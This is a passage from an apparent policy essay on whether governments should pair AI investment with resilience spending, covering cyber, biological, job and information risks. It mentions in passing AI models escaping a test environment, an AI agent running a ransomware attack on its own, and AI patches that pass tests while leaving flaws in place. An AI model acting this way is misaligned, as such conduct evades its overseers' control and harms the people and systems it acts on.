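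People are the bottleneck at several stages. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Its new service offers open-source projects free scans and lets their maintainers check the results. This removes a queue at Anthropic but can create one among maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 assessed, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine still awaited a decision (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)).

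VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, and its criticism is somewhat one-sided. The ledger leaves out flaws that large companies find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Unlike many open-source projects, such companies can pay engineers to write fixes.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But private reporting is meant to let maintainers fix flaws before criminals can use them, so the low number could also mean that the reporting worked.

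AI can also write software repairs, but they are not always good. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to fix six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six difficult cases are weak evidence of how models handle simple flaws, and newer models may do better. Still, a government should be wary of installing such repairs without expert review.

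Installation, the last step, can fail even when the repair is good, as with the 15 percent of PHP servers that were too old to receive October's official fix. Public money would therefore probably do more good at the later stages than in searching for more vulnerabilities. Governments could pay maintainers, fund testing, and send engineers to hospitals and water companies to install repairs. Britain's £70 million vulnerability centre will need to do some of this for its discoveries to protect anyone.

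Another approach is to remove whole classes of software flaws. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds a project called TRACTOR that aims to translate C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Translating a program takes longer than fixing a single flaw, but maintainers would have fewer flaws to fix later.

### Biological threats

A contagious pathogen spreads without further action by the attacker, so a small failure can become a large one. AI might help someone design or produce such a pathogen, but most defences against it are the same as those against a natural epidemic.

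Screening DNA orders is the earliest defense. Companies that make DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. Someone with harmful instructions from an AI model would then struggle to get the materials.

The evidence on screening DNA orders is mixed. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported in Science that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its developers improved the software, it caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve quickly, but only where suppliers use it properly. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make DNA, which would let them avoid a rule that covers only mail-order suppliers.

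Surveillance helps because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found nine days earlier is an eighth of the size. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone in the city had been paralysed, and offered young children an extra vaccine dose. They knew which virus to look for, but to detect a new pathogen, laboratories would need to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and watch for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common, which is harder and more expensive.

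Countermeasures include vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines arrived less than a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was very fast by historical standards but too slow to prevent the first waves. Reusable respirators work against almost any airborne pathogen, so they protect nurses and power station staff from the first day of an outbreak.

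Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. A single measure is therefore unlikely to be enough. Most of what Britain's £165 million for biosecurity will buy would also be useful in a natural epidemic, which makes the spending easier to justify to people who doubt that AI will help anyone make a weapon.

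### Jobs and income

If AI put many people out of work at once, they would spend less, so local shops and landlords would lose income too. Unemployment insurance limits this by replacing part of the lost wages. Bengio and colleagues also list systems for spotting occupations at risk, training partnerships between governments and companies, and lifelong learning.

Income support costs far more than most other resilience measures. Paying 500,000 people $400 a week for 26 weeks would cost $5.2 billion. But a government pays most of this only if the jobs disappear, so the preparation can be cheap. It might involve updating the payment system and deciding beforehand when to extend benefits.

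Governments have reason to be cautious about retraining, given its record. Hyman (2018) studied an American programme for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. Participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications had failed, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end. A large evaluation of ordinary federal job training (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) found that access to funded courses did not raise earnings over 30 months. AI adds the risk that workers will retrain for jobs that it is about to change too.

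Other proposals would give people a share of AI's gains in advance. Navin Girishankar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls for an "AI Homestead" policy to help the middle class build wealth as well as earn wages. CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* describes the plan as "access before the frontier closes" instead of redistribution afterwards. Wealth takes years to build, so somebody who lost a job next month would still need unemployment insurance.

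AI companies have so far paid for research and small programmes. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and that OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. Divided among the 500,000 workers above, OpenAI's money would come to $100 each. Only governments can insure people against a shock of that size. Waiting is also risky, as Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass unemployment could lead to instability that is harder to deal with than the first job losses.

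### Information and public trust

AI makes it easier to produce convincing lies and to dismiss the truth. A politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". A society therefore needs ways to confirm what is real as well as spot fakes.

Banks can use both AI and simple procedures to protect against fraud. In one case, a criminal took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to request a $1.5 million transfer. According to Anthropic, one of its models helped the bank detect and stop the fraud. Staff can also call the customer back on a number the bank already has, which is cheaper and works however convincing the imitation is.

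For the wider public, one of the better-tested measures is "prebunking", which teaches people common manipulation tricks before they encounter them. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short prebunking videos as YouTube advertisements. When tested within a day, viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising the tricks. Each view cost around five cents, so reaching ten million people once would cost about $500,000. The effect is small, and recognising a trick in a quiz is easier than resisting it when a friend shares it.

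Technical tools can help but are less dependable. Detection software has to keep up with the models that make the fakes. Provenance systems, which record an image's origin and edits, avoid this problem but work only if cameras, editing programs and platforms all support them. They may also make genuine photographs without a record look suspicious.

AI also poses risks beyond false information. *Navigating the uncharted*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists four research priorities: emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud, overreliance on AI for critical decisions, and instability in financial markets. The institute is still collecting basic evidence about who uses these systems and how, so it is too early to say which protections work.

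### What AI companies propose, and what they leave out

Two leading developers published plans for societal resilience in June 2026. The more detailed plan, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), recommends several biological defences: DNA screening, early-warning systems, respirators for essential workers, and cleaner air in public buildings. For cyber defence, it proposes funding engineers to help small utilities and a reserve of replacement equipment for electricity and water networks. It also calls for national cyber agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as they do now, each in under seven days. This would address part of the backlog that Anthropic's own scans have helped create.

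OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses resilience more briefly and uses the word more broadly. It calls for investment in biodefence, cybersecurity and rapid response, but its resilience strategy also includes stricter controls on chip exports and more American computing capacity, which it describes as "a frontier safety strategy". Under the definitions used for Britain's budget, most of this is competitiveness investment or prevention. A government that accepted OpenAI's wording could report spending on data centres as resilience spending.

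Both companies have an interest in the outcome, because they sell the kind of AI they want defenders to use and ask for legal protection so that developers can share safety information. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. This is a reasonable precaution, but large developers can afford an evaluation more easily than small ones. Neither plan includes a cost estimate for its resilience measures or a proposal that developers pay for them.

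Self-interest does not fully explain the plans. Anthropic would earn little from respirator stockpiles, and both companies accept new legal duties. Many of their biological and cyber proposals resemble those of researchers who have no product to sell.

The differences are clearest in what the companies leave out. Neither plan has a programme for people who lose their jobs, although OpenAI refers to a separate paper on industrial policy. Neither deals with emotional dependence on AI companions, a possible harm from the industry's own products. Bernardi and colleagues want companies to release new models in stages to give society time to adapt, and private organisations to share the cost of adaptation with governments and philanthropists. Jackson plans for "a world of normal AI accidents" and sets out options for individuals, firms and infrastructure operators as well as governments. A government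 that relied only on the companies' plans would prepare mainly for deliberate attacks and could neglect ordinary failures and lost income.

### Measuring resilience

A government that funds resilience will want to know whether the spending works. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) proposes indicators in three groups. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make a country easier to harm, coping capacity covers what it can do during and just after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers its longer-term policies. For example, a country that depends heavily on digital services is more vulnerable to cyberattacks. Its coping capacity depends partly on how many security specialists it has and how quickly its organisations install patches, and its adaptive capacity depends partly on whether it is training more specialists.

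Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, the screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the government's own cyber security. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. They also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They left out loss of control because researchers have not yet agreed on the definitions needed to measure a country's readiness for it.

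For biological risks, the team relied partly on the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared, so the pandemic was a rare test of whether such scores predict outcomes. They scored each of 195 countries out of 100 on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on its health system, international commitments and general risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while New Zealand was 35th with 54.0. The United States and Britain then had far higher death rates from COVID-19 than New Zealand.

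Early studies found the same problem more widely. Abbey and colleagues (2020) concluded that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, handled the pandemic. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had more reported cases and deaths. These comparisons were unfair to well-prepared countries, because countries that test more find more cases, and rich countries tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die of COVID-19.

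Later researchers tried to correct for this, with conflicting results. A large international team in The Lancet (2022) adjusted for age and other factors and still found no meaningful link between the index and infection or fatality rates. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) for age. In their main analysis, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, but the result disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. The index may have had some predictive value, but the evidence for it is fragile.

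The Lancet study found that people's trust in their government and in one another was associated with lower infection rates. If the relationship was causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40 percent of infections. This kind of trust is hard to build through spending, and a country can have excellent laboratories without it.

A single score can also hide a serious weakness. The United States ranked first overall in 2019 but 175th for access to health care. Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total for Australia, and governments would be wise to likewise publish each indicator separately. They should also measure performance where they can. How long a hospital takes to restore its records in an unannounced exercise is better evidence of resilience than whether it has a recovery plan.

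## Arguments for pairing

The case for pairing requires a reason to plan or fund competitiveness and preparedness together, not just a reason to spend more on preparedness. A hospital that recovers quickly from an attack, for example, is worth having whether or not its government also subsidises chip designers. Supporters of pairing can appeal to a country's net benefit from AI, the risk of a public backlash, uncertainty about the future, and the politics of budgets. Only the political argument gives much support to strong pairing.

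### Gaining more by losing less

Jackson argues that a country that limits AI's costs can overtake one that got advanced AI first. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Damaging AI incidents will keep happening, even if companies and governments try to prevent them.
2. Countries compete over the net benefit they accumulate across many years, more than over who gets advanced AI first.
3. Resilience can cut the costs of AI by enough to make up for a late start.
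4. Therefore a country that wants to compete in AI should make resilience a central part of its strategy.

The claim that incidents are unavoidable comes from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow studied systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees. These systems also run so fast and with so little slack that operators cannot stop a fault from spreading. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems more common. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had mature governance for them.

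However, most AI incidents so far have cost fairly little and have mainly hurt whoever caused them, as Jackson accepts. Perrow also noted that accidents seldom spread in complex organisations with plenty of slack, such as universities. Small incidents therefore seem certain and large ones only possible. But slack costs money, and paying for it is a form of resilience, so Perrow's exception hardly weakens the case for pairing.

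Premise 2, that long-run net benefit decides the contest, conflicts with the common view of AI as a sprint. Jackson replies that winning the sprint would only start a stream of benefits, and that rivals would probably get the technology soon afterward. Rivals might also start without the winner's debts, since American investment in advanced AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Sebastian Mallaby similarly said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. The premise would be false if the first country gained a lead that nobody could ever close, a case Jackson sets aside.

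Whether resilience could make up for a late start depends on how much damage AI does. Jackson imagines four futures in which AI brings large benefits but causes different amounts of damage, and he compares the incidents in them to fires.

| Future | Incidents | What resilience would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | Occasional small fires, mostly confined to one firm | Who moves slightly faster |
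| Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent fires, some of which spread | Who pulls ahead over time |
| Small net cost | Wildfires that cross industries and perhaps borders | Who gains and who loses |
| Significant net cost | A firestorm, close to catastrophe but short of human extinction | Who survives |

He illustrates the two middle futures with a country that gets AI late but has costs 5 percent lower. This country eventually overtakes the leader if AI brings a small net benefit. If AI brings a small net cost, the leader falls further into loss each year while the latecomer earns a tiny gain. The 5 percent is hypothetical and the graphs have no dates, but the dates can be worked out with a little algebra.

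Suppose AI brings the leading country a benefit *b* and a cost *c* every year. A more resilient follower starts *d* years later, gets the same yearly benefit, and avoids a share *r* of the cost. After *t* years the leader has accumulated

*t*(*b* − *c*),

and the follower has accumulated

(*t* − *d*)(*b* − (1 − *r*)*c*).

The two totals are equal when

*t* = *d*(*b* − (1 − *r*)*c*) ÷ (*rc*).

The leader's head start is worth the delay times the annual net benefit, *d*(*b* − *c*), and the follower closes the gap by its annual cost saving, *rc*. With an annual benefit of 100, an annual cost of 90, a cost saving of 5 percent and a delay of five years, the head start is worth 50 and the follower gains 4.5 a year. It catches up about 11 years after its own start, or 16 years after the leader's. If the annual cost is 20 instead, the head start is worth 400 and the follower gains 1 a year.

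| Yearly cost of AI (benefit = 100) | Years until the follower overtakes |
|---|---|
| 95 | 10 |
| 90 | 16 |
| 75 | 38 |
| 50 | 105 |
| 20 | 405 |

The overtaking argument therefore works only if AI's costs are close to its benefits. If costs exceed benefits, the follower is ahead from the first day only because it has not started, which is a reason to wait rather than to build resilience. If the benefits were 100, a 5 percent saving in cost would turn the follower's loss into a gain only if the cost were between 100 and about 105. A country that waited might also suffer from the leader's accidents, since damage in the wildfire future can cross borders.

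Even when costs are high, the calculation overstates the follower's position because it treats a gain in 20 years as equal to a gain today. If a government discounts future gains by 5 percent a year, the follower takes about 25 years to catch up instead of 16, and at rates above roughly 7.5 percent it never catches up. With a cost of 20, a discount rate of just 0.3 percent is enough to keep the leader ahead permanently.

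Benefits may also grow as a country gains experience with AI. Suppose they start at 100 and rise by 1 with each year of experience. The leader, with five more years of experience, then earns 5 more than the follower every year, which outweighs the 4.5 that the follower saves. Jackson points out that late adopters can learn from the leader's mistakes and use a more mature technology. A follower that could copy all of the leader's experience would not have this disadvantage, but one that had to train its own workers and rebuild its own firms would.

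Resilience would also slow the follower's progress. If the follower gave up 2 a year for it, it would gain only 2.5 a year on the leader and need 25 years to catch up instead of 16. If it gave up 4.5 a year, it would never catch up. The leader could also adopt the same protection, which would remove the follower's advantage.

Most of these problems disappear if a government seeks a larger net benefit rather than insisting on first place. A measure is then worth funding whenever it saves more than it costs, whichever country is ahead. This argument supports more preparedness even if AI's costs are low. It also supports weak pairing, because each bank or hospital that adopts AI adds to what can go wrong, so a government that subsidises adoption should plan for accidents at the same time. Jackson wants competitiveness and preparedness in one strategy, and notes that many resilience measures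 concern how organisations use AI, so they need not slow its development. His argument does not require the funding of one to depend on the other.

Nobody knows which row of the table is realistic. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be partly guesswork, but even a rough range could help distinguish a 16-year race from a 405-year one.

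### A disaster that turns the public against AI

CNAS is concerned with a cost that would fall on the AI industry itself. Its argument runs as follows:

1. If the government waits for threats to appear before it adopts safeguards, a catastrophic AI incident may happen.
2. Such an incident would cause a public backlash that held back American AI for years.
3. Preparedness would avert the incident or prevent panic afterwards.
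4. Therefore preparedness protects the country's investment in AI.

Few people would deny that a catastrophe is possible, and OpenAI's models have escaped from a test environment since CNAS wrote in November 2025. Most of the dispute is about the backlash. CNAS compares it to the one that followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which it believes "derailed nuclear energy development for decades". Its evidence is a 2012 BBC report on the first American reactor approvals since the 1970s and an article by Janet Egan of CNAS and Cole Salvador. Historians and economists have studied the American case more closely, and they disagree.

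In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Utilities cancelled 51 American reactors between 1980 and 1984, according to *40 Years After the Three Mile Island Nuclear Disaster* (2019), a statement by the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) conclude that the accident stopped the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions and 2.3 million premature deaths. Those are the estimated benefits of a large nuclear expansion, and their loss can be attributed to the accident only if the expansion would otherwise have taken place.

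There is good reason to doubt that American nuclear power would have kept growing without the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry was already struggling to compete on cost. Orders for new reactors had fallen from about forty in 1973 to two in 1978. *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?*, from the free-market Manhattan Institute, blames construction costs that rose sharply because of "one-off" designs and changing regulations.

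Because regulations were changing, the popular version could be partly true. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a longer treatment on Koomey's website, describes that version as the claim that safety rules introduced after the accident made reactors so slow and expensive to build that they could no longer compete. If that is partly right, the accident caused some of the cancellations after 1979, even though utilities gave financial reasons for them, but the 40 percent figure doesn't show how many.

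Other countries' experience is also mixed. France connected most of its reactors to the grid after 1979. Italy closed its plants after a 1987 referendum, held the year after the far worse accident at Chernobyl. In the United States, Three Mile Island most likely deepened and prolonged a decline that had begun for other reasons. CNAS is right that an accident can hurt an industry for a long time, but "derailed" overstates the accident's role.

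This suggests that the damage from a backlash against AI would depend on how well the industry was doing beforehand. American utilities in 1979 could burn coal instead, and many already regretted their reactor orders. The companies in the Deloitte survey were giving more workers access to AI, so they would probably be slower to give it up after an accident at another firm. But a backlash against AI could also take effect sooner, because a government can restrict software, as Chinese regulators did with the agent OpenClaw, much faster than it can close a power station.

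Three Mile Island gives mixed support to premise 3, that preparedness would prevent the panic. The reactor's containment building worked, little radiation escaped, and nobody is known to have died, but limiting the physical harm was not enough to reassure the public. Officials gave confusing and conflicting accounts during the first days, and more than 100,000 people left the area. The confused communication supports CNAS's argument that a well-practised response would keep a single setback from causing a panic that leads to years of delay. A government that wants to prevent a backlash should probably rehearse what it will tell people as carefully as how it will stop the system.

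Preparing for accidents will not help much if people are angry about something else. Jackson mentions a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman, apparently by an opponent of a local data centre. Lost jobs could provoke a much larger reaction even if no AI system failed. Calming the public may also conflict with other aims of AI policy. Mallaby argued on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that American policymakers' goals of staying ahead of China, reassuring an anxious public and keeping innovation alive are in tension.

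Of the three arguments that do not depend on politics, this one is the most closely connected to competitiveness, because the loss would fall on the investment itself. A government that spends £750 million on a supercomputer has a financial reason to keep the public willing to accept its use. That supports weak pairing and, to some extent, strong pairing, because each new investment increases the sum at risk, although CNAS does not propose linking the two budgets. The same reasoning would also justify spending on preventing the accident. CNAS calls risk management a prerequisite for progress, but the nuclear history does not support a claim that strong, and "insurance" would be more accurate.

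### Planning without a reliable forecast

The argument from uncertainty does not depend on any particular disaster:

1. Nobody can reliably forecast how quickly AI will advance or how much harm it will do.
2. Resilience would be useful under most of the forecasts that experts take seriously.
3. A government that cannot tell which forecast is right should favour measures that do reasonably well under most of them.
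4. Therefore it should pay for resilience alongside whatever it invests in competitiveness.

RAND's researchers come closest to making the whole argument. Jackson presents resilience as a hedge, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a national strategy around that idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Frelinger and Mueller fear that a race to build it could lead to war, because each side may expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the Cold War, when the superpowers found ways to make their nuclear rivalry more stable, they want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes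 and to leave later decision makers as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, start from a less alarmed view of AI but reach a similar recommendation. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and that people should not think of it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. In the new essay, which announces a research organisation called STABL, they chart opinion on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational habits.

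On this chart, AI executives who expect a century of progress within a few years take the technology seriously but not the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to make AI safer mainly by slowing its development. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery and that clinical trials will still take years, and then ask how regulators could make the trials faster.

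They argue for resilience because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore think society cannot rely only on alignment (making models behave as intended) or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They want a broad range of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it repeatedly. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

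Researchers who expect slow change and researchers who fear a superpower crisis both recommend resilience, which gives premise 2 some support. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance. It offers these as an alternative to a proposal by Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang that great powers deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

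Some of this agreement is only about the word "resilience". Kapoor and colleagues use it to mean the ability of society and its institutions to cope with widely available AI. Frelinger and Mueller largely mean protecting the AI ecosystem and countering an enemy's weapons, and a treasury might reasonably record much of that as defence or competitiveness spending. The two recommendations could therefore share few budget lines.

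The claim also holds better for general protection than for specialised equipment. Offline hospital records and most biosecurity measures would be useful even if AI never caused an incident. Jackson points out that most resilience measures work before anyone knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty agent caused the damage. By contrast, a system for shutting down runaway models would be worth little if no model ever ran away.

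A hedge can cost more than it saves, so Premise 3 needs a numerical example. Suppose a resilience programme costs 2 a year and cuts AI's costs by 5 percent.

| Yearly cost of AI | Amount saved | Net result of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | −1 |
| 60 | 3 | +1 |
| 100 | 5 | +3 |

A government that buys the programme could lose at most 1 a year by doing so, compared with 3 if it refuses. Buying is therefore the cautious choice if the government has no idea which row is right, but it should not buy if it has good evidence that AI's yearly costs will stay below 40. Believers in very rapid progress might object that hospital back-ups would matter little in a world run by superintelligence. They may be right about that world, but hospitals would still need back-ups until then, and progress might stop before that point.

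Robert Maginnis called for a "dual-track strategy" in a Fox News opinion article about the US AI Action Plan. He praised the plan but thought it incomplete, and wanted the country to pursue innovation and prepare for disaster "with equal urgency". The second track would include "break-glass" plans for AI emergencies, stronger infrastructure, and cyber defences that work even when the attacker is unknown. The article shows that pairing the two goals can appeal to supporters of rapid AI development. Equal urgency does not mean equal budgets, and Maginnis gave no figures for either track.

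These arguments support a weak form of pairing, in which a government that bets heavily on one AI future should check in the same plan how it would manage in the others. They give less support to a permanent fixed ratio between the two budgets. The right ratio depends on a guess about how dangerous AI is, and a government that starts out uncertain should expect to revise that guess.

### Why preparedness loses budget fights

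The political argument accepts that preparedness may be good value and asks why governments still buy so little of it:

1. Voters reward politicians for help after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand.
2. Politicians therefore underfund preparedness when it has to compete for money alone.
3. Competitiveness investment has stronger political backing, which preparedness could share if a rule tied the two together.
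4. Therefore a government that wants lasting preparedness should tie its funding to competitiveness investment.

The evidence for the first two steps comes mainly from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which examines storms, floods and other natural disasters. The paper does not discuss AI or propose pairing, so the rest of the argument is an inference from its results.

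Healy and Malhotra combined data for American counties on the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal spending by programme, and estimated disaster damage. They counted payments such as compensation for lost crops as relief, and projects such as flood control as preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study that put preparedness at 3 percent of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010.

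They then estimated how the vote for the president's party in each county changed with spending there over the three years before the election. In simplified form, the equation is

vote = county effect + year effect + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote + error.

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as a consistent Republican lean or a location on a hurricane coast. The year effect removes changes that affected the whole country, such as a recession. With both removed, the model tests whether a county's vote changes when its own spending rises or falls. The measure of spending is the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, because a few counties receive very large sums.

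The coefficient on relief was 0.454 and strongly significant. If the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party could expect to gain 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. By this estimate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error includes the possibility of a small reward for preparedness, but only one much smaller than the reward for relief.

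Voters seemed to care a great deal about who received the money. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Healy and Malhotra found little sign that timing or visibility explained voters' indifference to preparedness, since voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and big projects as well as small ones. Direct payments made up only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to individuals. The result is discouraging because most preparation for AI incidents would also be a shared good.

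The neglect appears to be expensive. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. That is a saving of $7.37 for each dollar spent. Projects keep preventing damage in later cycles, though they wear out. Assuming annual interest of 4 percent and depreciation of 6 percent, Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness is worth about $15 in total.

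The $15 figure is an average, and the next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. The $7.37 estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error implies that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. And the damage that levees have prevented is very weak evidence of the return on an AI emergency plan. The voting result may apply to AI better than the savings estimates do, because it concerns how people judge spending they rarely notice.

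More recent research casts doubt on premise 1. Most Americans in both parties support disaster prevention and would vote for candidates who pursue it, according to research by Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg described in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate public support. The study in Route Fifty suggests that opponents of preparedness lack information about its advantages, and that living through disasters does not by itself change their minds.

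The findings can be reconciled if voters like preparedness when somebody describes it to them but seldom hear about it otherwise. Surveys and campaign speeches tell people about the policy, but a new drainage channel draws little attention, and nobody can see the flood it prevented. Healy and Malhotra give an example that fits this explanation. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, the president's party, was 1.9 points more favourable in the counties involved than elsewhere. The counties may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that visible preparedness can win votes.

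Public interest can also rise after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64 percent of the vote. The September 11 attacks led to heavy spending on airport security, which is visible to passengers. An AI disaster could have the same effect. But a government that waits for one will make its first plan only after people have suffered losses, and Healy and Malhotra think public concern usually fades.

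Premise 2 concerns whether politicians act on these incentives. A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the previous election received 1.8 percent more relief spending on average. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern, as one would expect if politicians saw nothing to gain from it. This evidence is indirect, because budgets also depend on officials, lobbyists and habit. If the surveys are right, some politicians may have misjudged their voters, and better information could achieve what pairing is meant to.

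The step to pairing, in premise 3, has the least evidence behind it. In its 2027 budget request, the American administration asked for more money for CAISI's model testing, which it justified on competitive grounds, and for a large cut to CISA, the cyber defence agency. This suggests that preparedness gets more support when it serves a competitive purpose, although the White House also had a separate quarrel with CISA.

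Pairing the budgets can protect preparedness only if the link is binding. Otherwise, a minister can publish both kinds of spending in one plan and cut the less popular kind a year later. A rule that releases money for a data centre only when a set share goes to preparedness would make that harder, because the minister would have to repeal the rule in public or give up the data centre too.

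## Arguments against pairing

Critics oppose pairing for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Some think preparedness would slow their country in a race it has to win, others want the race to stop, and others distrust the companies that would receive much of the money. An objection may apply to any preparedness spending, to planning it together with competitiveness investment (weak pairing), or only to making the funding of one depend on the other (strong pairing).

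### Cost, delay and regulation

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Many American officials and business groups have argued along the same lines:

1. The country that builds and adopts AI fastest will gain the most, and America's lead is small.
2. Preparedness takes money, skilled people and political attention away from building.
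3. Many of the harms it addresses are speculative.
4. Once a government has an agency that studies AI risks, regulation will follow.
5. Therefore a country that wants to lead in AI should spend little on preparedness and keep it out of investment policy.

David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" until March 2026, estimates that the US leads China by six to nine months and warns that overregulation could lose it that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). His opinion still matters because he chairs the council of science advisers that the Super Intelligence Force has commissioned to write its report. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) welcomed Vance's speech as a much-needed turn away from debates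 about safety.

Most of these complaints are about regulation, and few are about spending. Vance himself said in Paris that he did not want all worries about safety to "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). By November 2026, Trump was telling Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*). Not all the harms are speculative, since an AI agent has already carried out a ransomware attack by itself.

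Preparedness spending is also very small compared with investment in AI. Suppose American investment in advanced AI is $300 billion a year and the government diverts $1 billion of it to preparedness. If progress slowed in proportion, the country would lose about 29 hours of progress a year, and a six-month lead would last 150 years. Delaying models would reduce the lead much more. A rule that held back every new model for 30 days would use up a sixth of it, although developers could work on the next model while they waited.

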